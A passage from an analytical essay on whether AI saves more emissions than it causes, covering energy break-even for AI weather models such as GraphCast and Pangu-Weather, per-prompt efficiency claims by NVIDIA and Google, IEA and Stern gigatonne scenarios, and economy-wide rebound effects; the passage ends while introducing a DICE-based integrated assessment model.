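This requires an energy figure for the physical model. The roadmap gives none for the IFS, because the published timing is for a newer set-up than the one scored in the roadmap. A rough estimate from the newer set-up is enough here. A 15-day forecast takes 46 minutes on 64 nodes. If each node draws 500 watts, the forecast uses about 25 kWh, or 8.2 kWh for every five days.

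| Model | Training (kWh) | Break-even in single five-day forecasts | Time at four a day | Break-even in 50-member ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's 2022 model | 37 | 5 | About a day | 1 |
| GraphCast | 2,900 | About 350 | Three months | 8 |
| Pangu-Weather | 62,000 | About 7,600 | Five years | About 150 |

A centre that made only single forecasts and changed models every year would recover the training energy of GraphCast but not that of Pangu-Weather. A centre that ran ensembles would recover both within weeks. FourCastNet also recovers its training energy quickly. Larsson, Landelius and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion-LAM* that training FourCastNet took about as much energy as one conventional 10-day forecast with 50 members.

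The IFS timing in this calculation is for a grid of about 9 km, while the two larger AI models use about 28 km. A physical model's computing needs rise with the cube of its resolution, so a 28 km version would use roughly a thirtieth of the energy. Against that version, GraphCast would have to make more than 10,000 single forecasts to break even on energy. But a 28 km physical model would forecast the pressure pattern less well than GraphCast, so the 9 km model is the fairer baseline for those forecasts. Someone who needs 9 km detail, such as the wind in a narrow valley, can't get it from GraphCast.

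Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate from published figures in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*. They found that AI models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physical model over a year of use, with training included. They conclude that AI could greatly reduce the carbon footprint of low-resolution forecasts. Even their highest figure is about a tenth of NVIDIA's 12,000.

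Whether to count a model's training energy depends on the question, as with the sensors in the Stockholm schools. ECMWF runs GraphCast and Pangu-Weather alongside its own AI model, and using those two added no training energy because other organisations had already trained them. A global estimate counts the training once, and the training energy per forecast falls as more centres use the model.

The estimates also leave out the computing used for failed experiments and for producing the training data. Most of these models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with a physical model. According to Clare, producing ERA5 took 15 billion billing units, as much as 83,000 physical forecasts, or 57 years of forecasts at four a day. Many climate researchers use ERA5 for other purposes, so it would be wrong to attribute all of that computing to the AI models. But estimates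 should include a share of the computing for future data sets that centres produce mainly to train AI.

Making the hardware also causes emissions. Colfescu and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of 1,312 kg of CO2e for a board with eight of its H100 GPUs. At 300 g per kWh, that equals the emissions from about 4,400 kWh of electricity. Training GraphCast used less than that, but a board also runs many other jobs during its life.

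NVIDIA's own figures for another model, CorrDiff, show how much training and larger ensembles can reduce the energy saving. CorrDiff turns a forecast on a 25 km grid into one on a 2 km grid, detailed enough to follow a typhoon towards the coast of Taiwan. *Power Tool* reports that CorrDiff does this 1,000 times faster than conventional methods and uses 3,000 times less energy for a single run. Here the energy ratio is three times the speed-up, which implies that the GPU system draws a third of the power of the machines it replaces.

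The same article gives a ratio of only 25 for a whole year with one retraining and ensembles of 1,000 forecasts. NVIDIA puts the saving at nearly a gigawatt-hour, so the new system would still use about 40 MWh a year. NVIDIA does not say whether the conventional system would make the same number of forecasts. If it did, the new system's runs would take only about 0.35 MWh at a ratio of 3,000, and retraining and idle machines would account for nearly all the rest. If it made fewer, the new system's larger ensembles would offset part of the saving per forecast. Either way, 25 is the figure that matters to a forecasting centre, and it is 120 times lower than the ratio for a single run.

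CorrDiff also needs a 25 km forecast as input. It replaces only the step that adds detail, so the model that produces the coarse forecast still has to run.

### Whether the physical model still runs

ECMWF has used its own AI model, the AIFS, for operational forecasts since February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It still runs its physical model alongside the AIFS. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) announces a second version of the AIFS together with a new version of the physical model, and says the centre aims "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both approaches.

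There are good reasons to run both models. The AIFS starts each forecast from ECMWF's analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that the centre produces with the help of the physical model. Forecasters also need variables and detail that the AI lacks, and another forecast to compare when the weather is unlike anything in the AI's training data. But while both models run, the AI adds to electricity use. At ECMWF's ratio of 1,000, an AI forecast adds about 0.1 per cent to the energy used by the physical forecast it duplicates, and training the AI adds more.

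The equation at the start of this section gives the number of old runs a centre has to stop to save energy. Suppose a centre makes 1,460 single five-day forecasts a year with the physical model, at 8.2 kWh each, and then trains and runs GraphCast. If it stops all the physical runs, it saves about 9,100 kWh in the first year. If it stops half, it saves about 3,100 kWh, and if it stops none, it uses 2,900 kWh more. It has to stop about a quarter of the runs to recover the training energy.

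I know of no forecasting centre that has reported a fall in its total electricity use because of AI models, and Colfescu and colleagues cite none. Without measurements of the energy used by individual forecasts, it would be hard to show what had caused such a fall. ECMWF could save energy by making fewer or coarser runs of its physical model. Ensembles take the largest share of computing at operational centres, so they offer the greatest potential savings.

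Larsson and colleagues warn that a centre can use faster computation either to produce the same ensemble with less energy or to produce a much larger one with the same energy. NVIDIA's main example is a larger ensemble. FourCastNet produced 1,000 forecasts, 20 times as many as a conventional 50-member ensemble, and about a dozen of them predicted extreme heat in Algeria in July 2018 three weeks ahead. The conventional ensembles missed it. If each forecast used 12,000 times less energy, the larger ensemble would still use about 600 times less than the conventional one, but the centre would save energy only if it stopped running the conventional one.

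The heatwave is an argument for large ensembles more than for better individual forecasts. If 12 in 1,000 forecasts predict an event, an ensemble of 50 from the same AI model has a 55 per cent chance of including no forecast that predicts it. Earlier warnings of a heatwave may be worth more than the electricity, but they are a benefit to forecasting and don't belong in a claim about energy savings.

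In climate models, AI often replaces only one component. Colfescu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the atmosphere in the climate model EC-Earth with an AI model and left the ocean unchanged, which cut the computing cost by about half. The general rule is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

where f is the share of the computing that the AI takes over and s is the speed-up of that part. If f is 0.5 and s is 1,000, the whole model runs only 1.998 times faster. Increasing s to 45,000 would leave the overall speed-up at almost exactly 2. Savings in data-centre cooling face the same limit.

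### Energy per prompt in language models

Suppliers of language models have made even larger claims about efficiency. In September 2025, NVIDIA stated that the energy efficiency of running large language models had improved 100,000-fold in ten years, a factor of about 3.2 each year, "demonstrating that accelerated computing is sustainable computing". NVIDIA did not explain what it had measured at the start of that period, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. The baseline is therefore probably the efficiency of an old chip on a task nobody used it for at the time.

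Multiplying such a ratio by today's use gives absurd savings. Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. If only 1 per cent of that had gone to language models, doing the same work 100,000 times less efficiently would have taken 415,000 TWh, 15 times the electricity the world used that year. Nobody would have run so many prompts if each had used that much more electricity, so most of the calculated saving never happened.

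Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 33 times less energy than a year earlier. This comparison is more meaningful because people used Gemini in both years. But the median describes only the prompt in the middle of the range, while total energy use depends on all of them. If 60 short prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and 40 long ones use 10 each, the median is 0.2 watt-hours and the total is 412. Halving the energy of the short prompts would halve the median but lower the total by only 1.5 per cent. Even if every prompt used 33 times less energy, the total would fall only if the number of prompts grew by less than a factor of 33.

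Google's data centres deliver more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years ago, but their electricity use still grew by 27 per cent in 2024. If efficiency improved at a steady rate over the five years, the amount of computing grew by about 80 per cent in 2024. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, report that Google's emissions in 2024 were 54 per cent higher than in 2019. They also cite the IEA's central projection, in which data centres use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024.

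*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) also compares Google's two figures, and it proposes five tests for claims of this kind. It applies them to Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix. It does not cover NVIDIA in these tests, but the company's 100,000-fold claim is easy to check in the same way.

| Test | Question | NVIDIA's claim |
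|---|---|---|
| Metric | Is the figure per unit or a total? | Per unit |
| Boundary | What does it include? | Running the models, without training them or making the chips |
| Reinvestment | What happened to the savings? | Not addressed |
| Burden shifting | Did the impact move elsewhere? | Not addressed |
| Governance | What ensures that total use falls? | Nothing |

According to Gujral and colleagues, a claim that fails the first three tests may still describe a real gain in efficiency. If it also fails the last two and the company presents its system as sustainable, the claim "begins to function as greenwashing". They use the term for the claim's effect on the public, not the company's motives. NVIDIA's sentence meets that standard because it draws a conclusion about sustainability from a per-unit figure.

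The tests differ in how well they separate good claims from bad ones. A reader can check the metric and the boundary from the claim itself. The governance test requires binding limits on energy, water and materials, which is as much a political demand as a test of evidence. A company that cut its total electricity use for ten years without any legal limit would fail it, although its claim to have cut consumption would be true. The growth in total use doesn't show that the efficiency gains were worthless. Data centres would have used more energy to handle the same number of prompts with less efficient chips, though cheaper prompts probably also led people to use more of them.

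Energy per prompt is still useful for calculating a particular product's footprint. If a company's AI assistant uses 33 times less energy per prompt, the footprint of running the model falls by the same factor for the same number of prompts.

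## Scaling a site result up to the world

Most of the savings described so far are for one building, one company or one forecasting centre. Claims of billions of tonnes come from scaling such savings up to whole sectors. This always requires a guess at how many people will adopt AI, and that guess often affects the total more than any engineering measurement does.

### The formula behind gigatonne figures

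For each sector, the analyst multiplies four numbers:

sector saving = E × a × r × p

The emissions AI could save in a sector are E × a × r × p. E is the sector's emissions in the forecast year. The addressable share, a, is the fraction of those emissions from equipment AI could control. The saving per site, r, is the percentage cut at a site that uses AI, and p is the share of addressable sites that adopt it. The world total is the sum of these savings over all sectors, minus any tonnes counted twice.

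The table applies the formula to heating and cooling in commercial buildings, with two sets of invented inputs.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector emissions in 2035 (Mt) | 2,500 | 3,000 | 1.2 |
| Addressable share | 35% | 70% | 2.0 |
| Saving per site | 9% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Adoption | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Sector saving (Mt) | 16 | 158 | 10 |

An analyst could defend every number in either column. Sector emissions depend on how fast power grids get cleaner. The addressable share might be 35 per cent if only buildings with digital controls count, and 70 per cent if other owners are assumed to install them. The two figures for savings per site are the ends of the range that trials in commercial buildings support. Adoption in 2035 is a guess in both columns. The totals differ tenfold, although no input differs by more than a factor of 2.5.

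The average saving also depends on the adoption rate. The first adopters tend to be large sites with modern controls and high energy bills, where AI saves the most. Suppose the first tenth of buildings save 15 per cent each and the next four tenths save 5 per cent. At 50 per cent adoption, the adopters' average saving is 7 per cent. An analyst who applied 15 per cent to all of them would get more than twice the true total.

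Double counting can also occur between sectors. If one AI application saves 1,000 TWh of electricity on a grid that emits 300 kg of CO2 per MWh, it avoids 300 Mt. If another application helps the grid absorb more wind power and cuts the grid's emissions to 200 kg per MWh, the first avoids only 200 Mt. Calculating each saving as if the other application did not exist, then adding the two, counts 100 Mt twice.

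### The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case

The 1,400 Mt that AI could avoid in 2035 comes from an IEA scenario called the Widespread Adoption Case. The agency estimated what existing AI applications would save if they were used across whole sectors, with real case studies as a guide. It assumed that industries would overcome many of today's barriers, such as limited data and systems that can't exchange information, but kept adoption lower where it thought a barrier would last, for example in regions with little digital infrastructure. It left out future inventions and did not subtract rebound from the total.

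The table lists savings and adoption levels that the IEA gives for each sector.

| Sector | Saving where AI is used | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-intensive industry | 2–6% | High, because these plants are already highly digital |
| Light industry | Over 10% in machinery and transport equipment, less in wood products and mining | High in the first group, lower in the second |
| Road freight | 2–10% from more economical driving, 10–20% for autonomous trucks | 50–70%, depending on the country |
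| Cars and buses | 5–10% from better routes or driving | Limited for autonomous driving, because few existing vehicles can be converted |
| Aircraft, ships and trains | Savings from better routes | Higher than on the roads |
| Buildings | About 10% from better control of heating, ventilation and cooling | Higher in commercial buildings than in homes, low in poorer countries |

The savings per site are mostly modest. The 10 per cent saving in buildings is near the bottom of the measured range. For road freight, the IEA expects savings of about 4 per cent of the sector's energy. At 50 to 70 per cent adoption, that implies 6 to 8 per cent per fleet, which is within the range for economical driving. However, the published evidence for vehicles is based mostly on calculated fuel use. Industry contributes the largest saving, but the evidence there is thinner because none of the controlled trials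 described earlier took place in a factory.

The adoption assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. The IEA calls the combined effect of these applications today "quite marginal" and says nothing now under way would lead to adoption on the assumed scale. Its web chapter adds that the effect "could be marginal" even in 2035 if governments and companies do not remove the barriers to adoption.

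The IEA projects that data centres will emit about 300 Mt in 2035 in its central projection and up to 500 Mt if AI grows faster. To match those emissions, the world would have to achieve 21 per cent of the savings in the agency's Widespread Adoption Case for 300 Mt, or 36 per cent for 500 Mt. The agency estimates that industry alone could save 300 Mt if AI applications reached about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15 per cent of other light industry.

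Press coverage kept the total and dropped some of the conditions. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* took its headline from a sentence in which the IEA also said that hopes of AI alone solving the problem were overstated. The article did report that the savings fall far short of what is needed. It put them at about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, the figure in the IEA's summary, but the chapter that derives the 1,400 Mt gives 4 per cent.

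### What the data-centre figure counts

The IEA estimates data centres' emissions from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It calculates the servers' electricity use, adds that of storage, network equipment and cooling, and multiplies the total by the emissions per unit of electricity. This covers everything data centres do, including video streaming and file storage. AI accounted for only about 15 per cent of their demand at the time of the 2025 report, according to an IEA estimate that Joshi quotes as highly uncertain. The figure therefore overstates AI's own footprint in this respect.

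It is too low on others because it leaves out backup generators, the networks that connect data centres to their users, AI that runs on phones and computers, the manufacture of chips and servers, and the sensors and controllers that the savings require. In the Stockholm schools, emissions from replacing controllers early and from the AI's share of the sensors and networks came to about 3 per cent of the avoided emissions. At that rate, the equipment for 1,400 Mt of savings would cause about 40 Mt of emissions. In the worst of the French wastewater plants, emissions from new equipment offset 30 to 45 per cent of the saving. If every site were like those, the equipment would cause 420 to 630 Mt, more than the data centres in the central projection.

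The emission factors for energy saved and energy used differ as well. The IEA puts the energy saving behind the scenario at 13.5 exajoules (EJ), or 3,750 TWh, and data centres' electricity use in 2035 at about 1,193 TWh. The savings are about three times the use in energy but nearly five times in emissions, because in the IEA's figures each MWh saved avoids 373 kg of CO2, while each MWh that data centres use causes only 251 kg. Burning coal directly releases about 340 kg per MWh, so the average MWh saved would have to avoid more CO2 than that. This is possible if much of the saving is factory electricity in countries with coal-fired grids, or if factories also avoid emissions by wasting less material. About a third of the emissions ratio depends on this difference in emission factors.

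The ratio of savings to data-centre emissions varies between IEA publications. The full 2025 report gives three with fast AI growth and nearly five in the central projection, which fits data-centre emissions of 500 and 300 Mt. The IEA web chapter on the same analysis gives three and four.

### The 2026 update

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) states that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 EJ by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers. Final energy is what reaches users, after losses in power plants. Industry accounts for 8 EJ of the saving. According to the 2025 report, buildings could save around 300 TWh of electricity, or 1.1 EJ. That leaves roughly 4.4 EJ for transport and heating fuel.

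This is the 2025 estimate in different units, since a note to the chart in the full IEA report refers back to the earlier analysis. A year of new data on AI use therefore did not confirm the figure. The agency did change its projection of data-centre emissions in 2035, from 300 Mt to about 350. It expects almost the same electricity use as before, so it must expect that electricity to be dirtier. The ratio of savings to data-centre emissions in the central projection falls from nearly five to four.

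The 2026 report also has better evidence on adoption. Most successes so far are individual case studies, and without changes in policy the agency expects AI use in energy to stay "limited and restricted to small-scale pilot initiatives". Smart meters make up 43 per cent of the world's electricity meters but only 10 to 15 per cent of gas meters, and a little over a quarter of cars have a built-in data connection. These shares limit how much of each sector AI can reach. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* summed up the report by contrasting slow adoption in energy with the 50 per cent growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres in 2025.

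The agency has become more cautious about adding up the effects. In a 2025 report, it compared the savings directly with data-centre emissions. Joshi quotes an IEA presentation of that report as concluding that the potential "far outweighs" those emissions even with rebound.

The 2026 report presents the savings alongside data-centre demand and the effect of faster economic growth, and warns that the three "cannot simply be combined" into a single net impact. The IEA still showed them side by side in a June 2026 presentation, without a total. But its *Artificial intelligence* web page still describes the possible cuts as "far larger than emissions from data centers", provided that barriers to adoption fall.

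### Stern and colleagues: three sectors

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year by 2035 in three sectors, a figure Google's executives now cite. Most of the researchers work at Systemiq, a consultancy, and the others at the London School of Economics (LSE). Much of their estimate depends on AI helping to invent better products and persuading people to buy them, whereas the IEA scaled up AI applications that already exist.

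| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (Gt) | Main assumption | Saving in 2035 (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | Solar and wind plants produce up to 20% more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Alternative proteins reach 18–50% of consumption instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | More shared trips, and electric-vehicle adoption 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | 27.2 | | 3.2–5.4 |

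For the adoption of new products, the researchers worked in four steps:

1. They rated each product on its price, its appeal and how easily people can get it, using five colours from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2).
2. They gave each rating a weight, with the help of expert opinion on which one matters most in that sector.
3. They converted the weighted score into a market share with an S-shaped curve, based on how similar technologies spread in the past. Such a curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.
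4. They rated each product for 2035 twice, with and without AI, and counted the difference in market share as AI's effect.

The size of the effect depends on how many colour ratings the researchers thought AI would move a product. On the steep part of the curve, a small change in rating can change market share a lot. No trial shows how much AI improves the taste of a meat substitute or how that affects sales, so the food estimate rests on the researchers' judgement.

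Food also accounts for 2.1 Gt of the published range's 2.2 Gt width. Multiplying the sector's 8.7 Gt by the extra market share reproduces the published savings almost exactly. For instance, a rise from 14 to 33 per cent is 19 points, and 19 per cent of 8.7 Gt is 1.65 Gt, against a published 1.6. The calculation therefore seems to treat alternative proteins as causing almost no emissions, unless the researchers expected the sector's emissions to grow enough to make up for those from alternative proteins.

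The power estimate has no range. It rests on AI raising the load factor of solar and wind plants, their actual output as a share of what they would produce at full power all year, by "up to" 20 per cent. Better forecasts can reduce the wind and solar power that grid operators leave unused, but they can't increase the amount of wind. If the extra output replaced fossil plants that emit 0.5 to 0.9 tonnes per MWh, avoiding 1.8 Gt would take 2,000 to 3,600 TWh a year, or 7 to 13 per cent of all the electricity the world used in 2024. A 5 per cent increase in load factor would save about 0.45 Gt.

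Stern and colleagues estimated that data centres and AI would add 0.4 to 1.6 Gt of emissions a year, a larger footprint than the IEA's. This counts all computing, not just the computing that serves the climate. They took power grid emissions from three IEA scenarios, held the underlying emission factors at their 2022 level, which ignores later gains in efficiency, and gave companies no credit for renewable-energy contracts. The net saving is then between 1.6 Gt (3.2 minus 1.6) and 5.0 Gt (5.4 minus 0.4), and the ratio of saving to footprint is between 2 and 13.5.

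AI still saves emissions overall if only one assumption fails. If food saves nothing, power and cars still save 2.3 Gt. If load factor also rises by only 5 per cent, the total falls to just under 1 Gt, in the middle of the researchers' range for AI's own emissions. Whether there is a net saving then depends on how fast data centres grow.

Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft and PwC and by Google and BCG because AI suppliers made them and did not disclose all their methods. Stern's team documents its own method much better, but outsiders can't rerun the calculation because Systemiq holds the data, which are "not openly available" because they are sensitive. Joshi also misreports one of the team's results as a 36 per cent cut in global emissions. The team wrote that AI would close 36 per cent of the gap between expected emissions and an ambitious climate path in the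 three sectors, which is a much smaller amount.

Adding the two estimates would overstate the savings. Both include savings from cars, and the cleaner grid in the second would reduce the emissions avoided by saving electricity in the first.

### Why estimate a potential at all

Defenders of these figures argue that a government needs to know how large the savings could be before it decides whether to pay for sensors, open up energy data or change the rules for grid companies. They do not claim that the savings will happen by themselves. The IEA estimates, for example, that industry offers larger savings than buildings, and it lists barriers that a government could address. Stern and colleagues argue that markets alone will not direct AI to these uses and call for an "active state". The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) recommends that governments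 encourage investment in the AI applications with the highest social and environmental returns.

This is a good argument for publishing the numerator, but not for dividing it by the emissions of data centres. A minister deciding whether to subsidise building controls needs to know what they cost and how much they save, and neither depends on how much electricity chatbots use. The ratio is relevant to a different question, whether AI as a whole is good or bad for the climate, and critics object to using it there.

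### Two kinds of AI in one ratio

Critics argue that the savings and the footprint come from different technologies. In a post that Joshi quotes, David Rolnick, who led the 2019 survey of climate uses of machine learning, complained that energy-intensive systems such as ChatGPT are mostly not the ones that benefit the climate. He said we can have the helpful systems without the energy-intensive ones. The journalist Karen Hao compares the word "AI" to the word "transport", which covers both bicycles and rockets, and says the benefits of the bicycle do not justify building the rocket.

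Suppose that AI causes half of the 300 Mt that the IEA expects from data centres in 2035, and that generative AI uses ten times as much energy as traditional AI, which is within the 6 to 14 times that Schneider Electric projects for 2030. Traditional AI then emits about 14 Mt and generative AI about 136 Mt. If all 1,400 Mt of savings come from traditional AI, it saves about 100 times what it emits and generative AI saves nothing, so the published ratio of nearly five is accurate for neither.

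Defenders first reply that they deliberately count more power use than they need to. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* stresses that the estimate of power use covers all of AI's activities, not only those that cut emissions. If the savings exceed that total, they exceed the footprint of the emission-cutting activities by even more. This arithmetic is right, and AI as a whole could well reduce emissions even if every critic is right about where the savings come from. Joshi therefore goes too far when he calls the net benefit "utterly implausible" on these grounds. But a net reduction would not show that the growth of generative AI contributed to it.

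To judge that growth, one has to compare a world with it and a world without it:

incremental ratio = extra savings due to the growth ÷ extra footprint due to the growth

If heating controllers and route planners would spread just as fast without new chatbots, their savings, however large, can't be credited to chatbots. Defenders of the claim have to show that generative AI adds savings of its own or speeds up the spread of these other tools.

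There are some reasons to think generative AI helps save energy. The IEA reports that advances in generative AI now help robots and self-driving vehicles interpret unfamiliar situations and follow instructions in ordinary language. Some narrow scientific tools that Joshi counts as traditional AI, such as models that propose new chemical structures, also use generative methods. If he defined traditional AI more strictly, his count would include more than four claims about generative AI. An assistant that writes software and explains data could also plausibly ease the lack of digital skills that energy companies named most often in the IEA's survey. However, the gains that companies report from such assistants are in working time, and no study cited here measures a resulting cut in energy use.

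The same survey also supports the critics. It did not list a shortage of computing power as an answer, and the closest option, missing digital infrastructure, ranked near the bottom. Building more data centres would not give a factory the sensors or trained staff it lacks.

Some generative AI in the energy industry works against emissions cuts by supporting oil and gas production. The IEA describes an AI agent built on a large language model that the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC tested for 90 days. According to the company, the agent made the processing of seismic data, which geologists use to find oil and gas, 70 per cent more accurate. Saudi Aramco is funding a Society of Petroleum Engineers project to load the society's library into a language model. The 1,400 Mt figure does not subtract any emissions that result from either project.

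The type of AI may matter less than its use. Suppose a text query takes 0.3 watt-hours and a task by an AI agent takes a thousand times as much (0.3 kWh), a multiple within the IEA's range of "hundreds or thousands". An agent that checked an office's heating once a day would use about 110 kWh a year. If it found the 31 MWh that the hypothetical office saved against similar buildings, it would save about 280 times the energy it used, before counting any sensors. A generative system can therefore avoid far more emissions than it causes when it is used to reduce heating.

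Most generative AI is used for purposes other than saving energy, such as writing, coding and making videos, and the IEA expects the growth in AI's energy use to come from new, demanding modes like agents. So the ratio would be informative if we knew how much computing is used to save energy and how much serves other purposes, but data-centre companies don't publish that split. Joshi notes that Google, Microsoft and Meta have each named AI as a main cause of their rising energy use or emissions, but none reports how much of its energy demand AI accounts for.

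## Rebound and economy-wide effects

Most estimates of what AI could save worldwide assume that people and companies go on doing the same things with less energy. They leave out rebound, which economists measure as the share of the expected saving that extra consumption cancels:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If engineers expect an AI controller to cut a building's energy use by 10 per cent and the rebound is 40 per cent, the building saves 6 per cent. A rebound of 100 per cent cancels the saving, and a larger one, which economists call backfire, raises consumption. With a rebound of 120 per cent, the expected cut of 10 per cent becomes an increase of 2 per cent. Backfire is also known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who predicted in 1865 that more efficient use of coal would raise Britain's demand for it (Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues,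 2020, *The climate impact of ICT*).

Direct rebound is extra use of a service that has become cheaper, such as keeping rooms warmer when heating costs less. Indirect rebound is extra demand for other goods and services, such as a flight paid for with the money saved on heating. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, defines economy-wide rebound as the result of both.

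Readings from a meter in the building include the direct rebound if the test lasts long enough for people to change their habits, so a seller who starts from such readings should not subtract it again. The readings never include the indirect rebound.

Savings can fall short for reasons other than rebound, and *Identifying the limits of the rebound effect* (Fawcett, 2018) sets out several. The formula would give a rebound of more than two-thirds for the Michigan insulation trial, but the homes had not become significantly warmer, so the predicted saving was probably too high.

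### Cheaper services and money spent elsewhere

Direct rebound in heating seems to be small. Santetti cites a model of Austrian households in which a 10 per cent improvement in the efficiency of fossil fuel use led to a direct rebound of 8 to 12 per cent. For road transport, He and colleagues cite a long-run estimate of about 32 per cent. The response can be much larger when AI changes the service itself. He and colleagues also cite projections that driverless vehicles could increase the distance travelled by up to 60 per cent. Rebound also occurs in computing when forecasting centres use a faster model to run larger ensembles.

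Indirect rebound depends on what the owner buys with the money saved. The hypothetical office that cut its gas use by 31 MWh avoided about 6.2 tonnes of CO2 and saved €3,100. If its owner spends that money on goods that cause 0.3 kg of emissions per euro, an invented but moderate figure, the purchases add 0.9 tonnes, a rebound of 15 per cent.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the Stockholm schools. They saved about €0.7 million but avoided only 259 tonnes, because their heat and electricity were already clean. If spending that money caused emissions of 0.3 kg per euro, it would add about 210 tonnes, a rebound of about 80 per cent. At 0.1 kg per euro, the rebound would be 27 per cent.

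The Austrian model suggests that indirect effects make up most of the rebound. Its total rebound was 65 per cent, and more than 50 percentage points of that came from outside the households' own fuel use.

### More output from the same plant

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 tonnes of a product a year and uses 1 MWh per tonne. AI cuts the energy per tonne by 10 per cent, and the lower cost lets the factory sell 8 per cent more. It now uses 108,000 × 0.9 = 97,200 MWh, a saving of 2.8 per cent instead of 10, so the rebound is 72 per cent.

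That figure is correct for the factory but may not hold globally. If the extra 8,000 tonnes replace a competitor's output that also used 1 MWh per tonne, the competitor uses 8,000 MWh less, and the two factories together save the full 10 per cent. Rebound in the wider economy occurs only if customers buy more in total.

He and colleagues cite a rebound estimate of 55 per cent for US manufacturing, based on ordinary efficiency gains. They state that no AI-specific rebound estimates exist for commercial buildings, industry or transport. Any figure for AI's rebound in these sectors therefore comes from other technologies.

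### Cheaper oil and gas

AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper to extract. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) describes how lower extraction costs can raise demand for oil and gas and slow the move away from them. Rottenberg and colleagues note, citing the IEA, that oil and gas companies were among the first to adopt AI.

For *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed a petroleum engineer and a climate policy researcher about how the oil industry uses AI. The engineer described how India's state oil company used AI to choose three drilling sites, and all three wells produced. The policy researcher said that AI helps oil companies "remain competitive for longer". Both acknowledged benefits such as finding methane leaks, but thought the industry mainly used AI to increase production.

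Two interviews are too few to show how common this is, and Schön and colleagues give no total for the extra production. The policy researcher said that outsiders have little information beyond promotional videos and occasional interviews.

If AI raised world oil consumption of about 100 million barrels a day by 1 per cent, it would add about 157 Mt of CO2 a year, at about 0.43 tonnes per barrel burned. That is roughly half of what the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035. Cancelling the IEA's 1,400 Mt of potential savings would take almost 9 million extra barrels a day. An effect that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily outweigh the savings from many building controllers.

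When AI helps one company produce more oil, some of that oil displaces a competitor's, so total consumption rises by less than the company's production. A fair estimate would have to work out how far AI lowers the world oil price and how much more oil people buy as a result.

### Why economists disagree about the size

Fawcett quotes a 2007 review that called the size of rebound effects "hotly disputed", and the range is still wide. These are some of the economy-wide estimates that Santetti collects:

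| Place | Method | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Model of the whole economy | 30% at first, 50% in the long run |
| Austria, households only | Model of the whole economy | 65% |
| Spain | Model of the whole economy | 87% in the long run |
| United States | Statistics on output, capital, labour and energy | 13% |
| United States | The same kind of statistics, with 39 other countries | 104% |
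| United States | Time series | About 100% after four years |
| 55 countries | Energy demand statistics | 90% at first, −36% in the long run |

A negative rebound means energy use fell by more than expected. The three American estimates range from 13 to 104 per cent even though they cover the same country, so most of that spread comes from their methods.

Models of the whole economy compare a simulation that includes an efficiency gain with one that doesn't. Their results depend heavily on assumptions about how easily companies can replace energy with labour or machines.

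Time-series studies use historical data on energy use, output and prices. They treat a fall in energy use that the other data cannot explain as an efficiency gain, then follow how long it lasts. Santetti used this method for the United States, allowing the relationships between these variables to change over time, and found a rebound close to 100 per cent, with savings that lasted no longer than three years. However, a mild winter also lowers energy use without changing output or prices, and when normal weather returns, the method could count the recovery in energy use as rebound.

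*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies that used a mixture of methods. Most found a rebound of 50 per cent or more. The paper concludes that rebound may erode more than half of expected savings, and that many global energy models leave out some of its causes.

The dispute is mostly about whether rebound is nearer 50 or 100 per cent. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that stresses how large rebound can be, still describes backfire in its *FAQ* as "by no means the norm". Freitag and colleagues reply that estimates below 100 per cent often leave out effects on the wider economy. They point out that emissions from digital technology have risen through seven decades of efficiency gains. But they concede that nobody can prove the gains caused the rise, and incomes and populations grew over the same period.

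How much this matters for an AI claim depends on the savings-to-footprint ratio. A net saving survives as long as

rebound < 1 − (1 ÷ ratio)

At the Stockholm schools' ratio of 30, the net saving disappears only when the rebound reaches 97 per cent. At the IEA's global ratios of three to nearly five, it disappears at a rebound of 67 to 79 per cent. Many published estimates of rebound are higher than that.

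### A model of the world economy to 2100

In August 2026 Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang published a model that includes both AI's savings and the growth it may cause. For *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, they extended DICE, a well-known model in which one world economy emits CO2, the CO2 warms the planet and the warming reduces output. They added an AI sector with its own equipment and workers, which affects emissions in three ways:

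- Computing causes emissions. The researchers set these at 220 Mt in 2020 and assumed that emissions per dollar of AI equipment would fall faster than in the rest of the economy until 2050.
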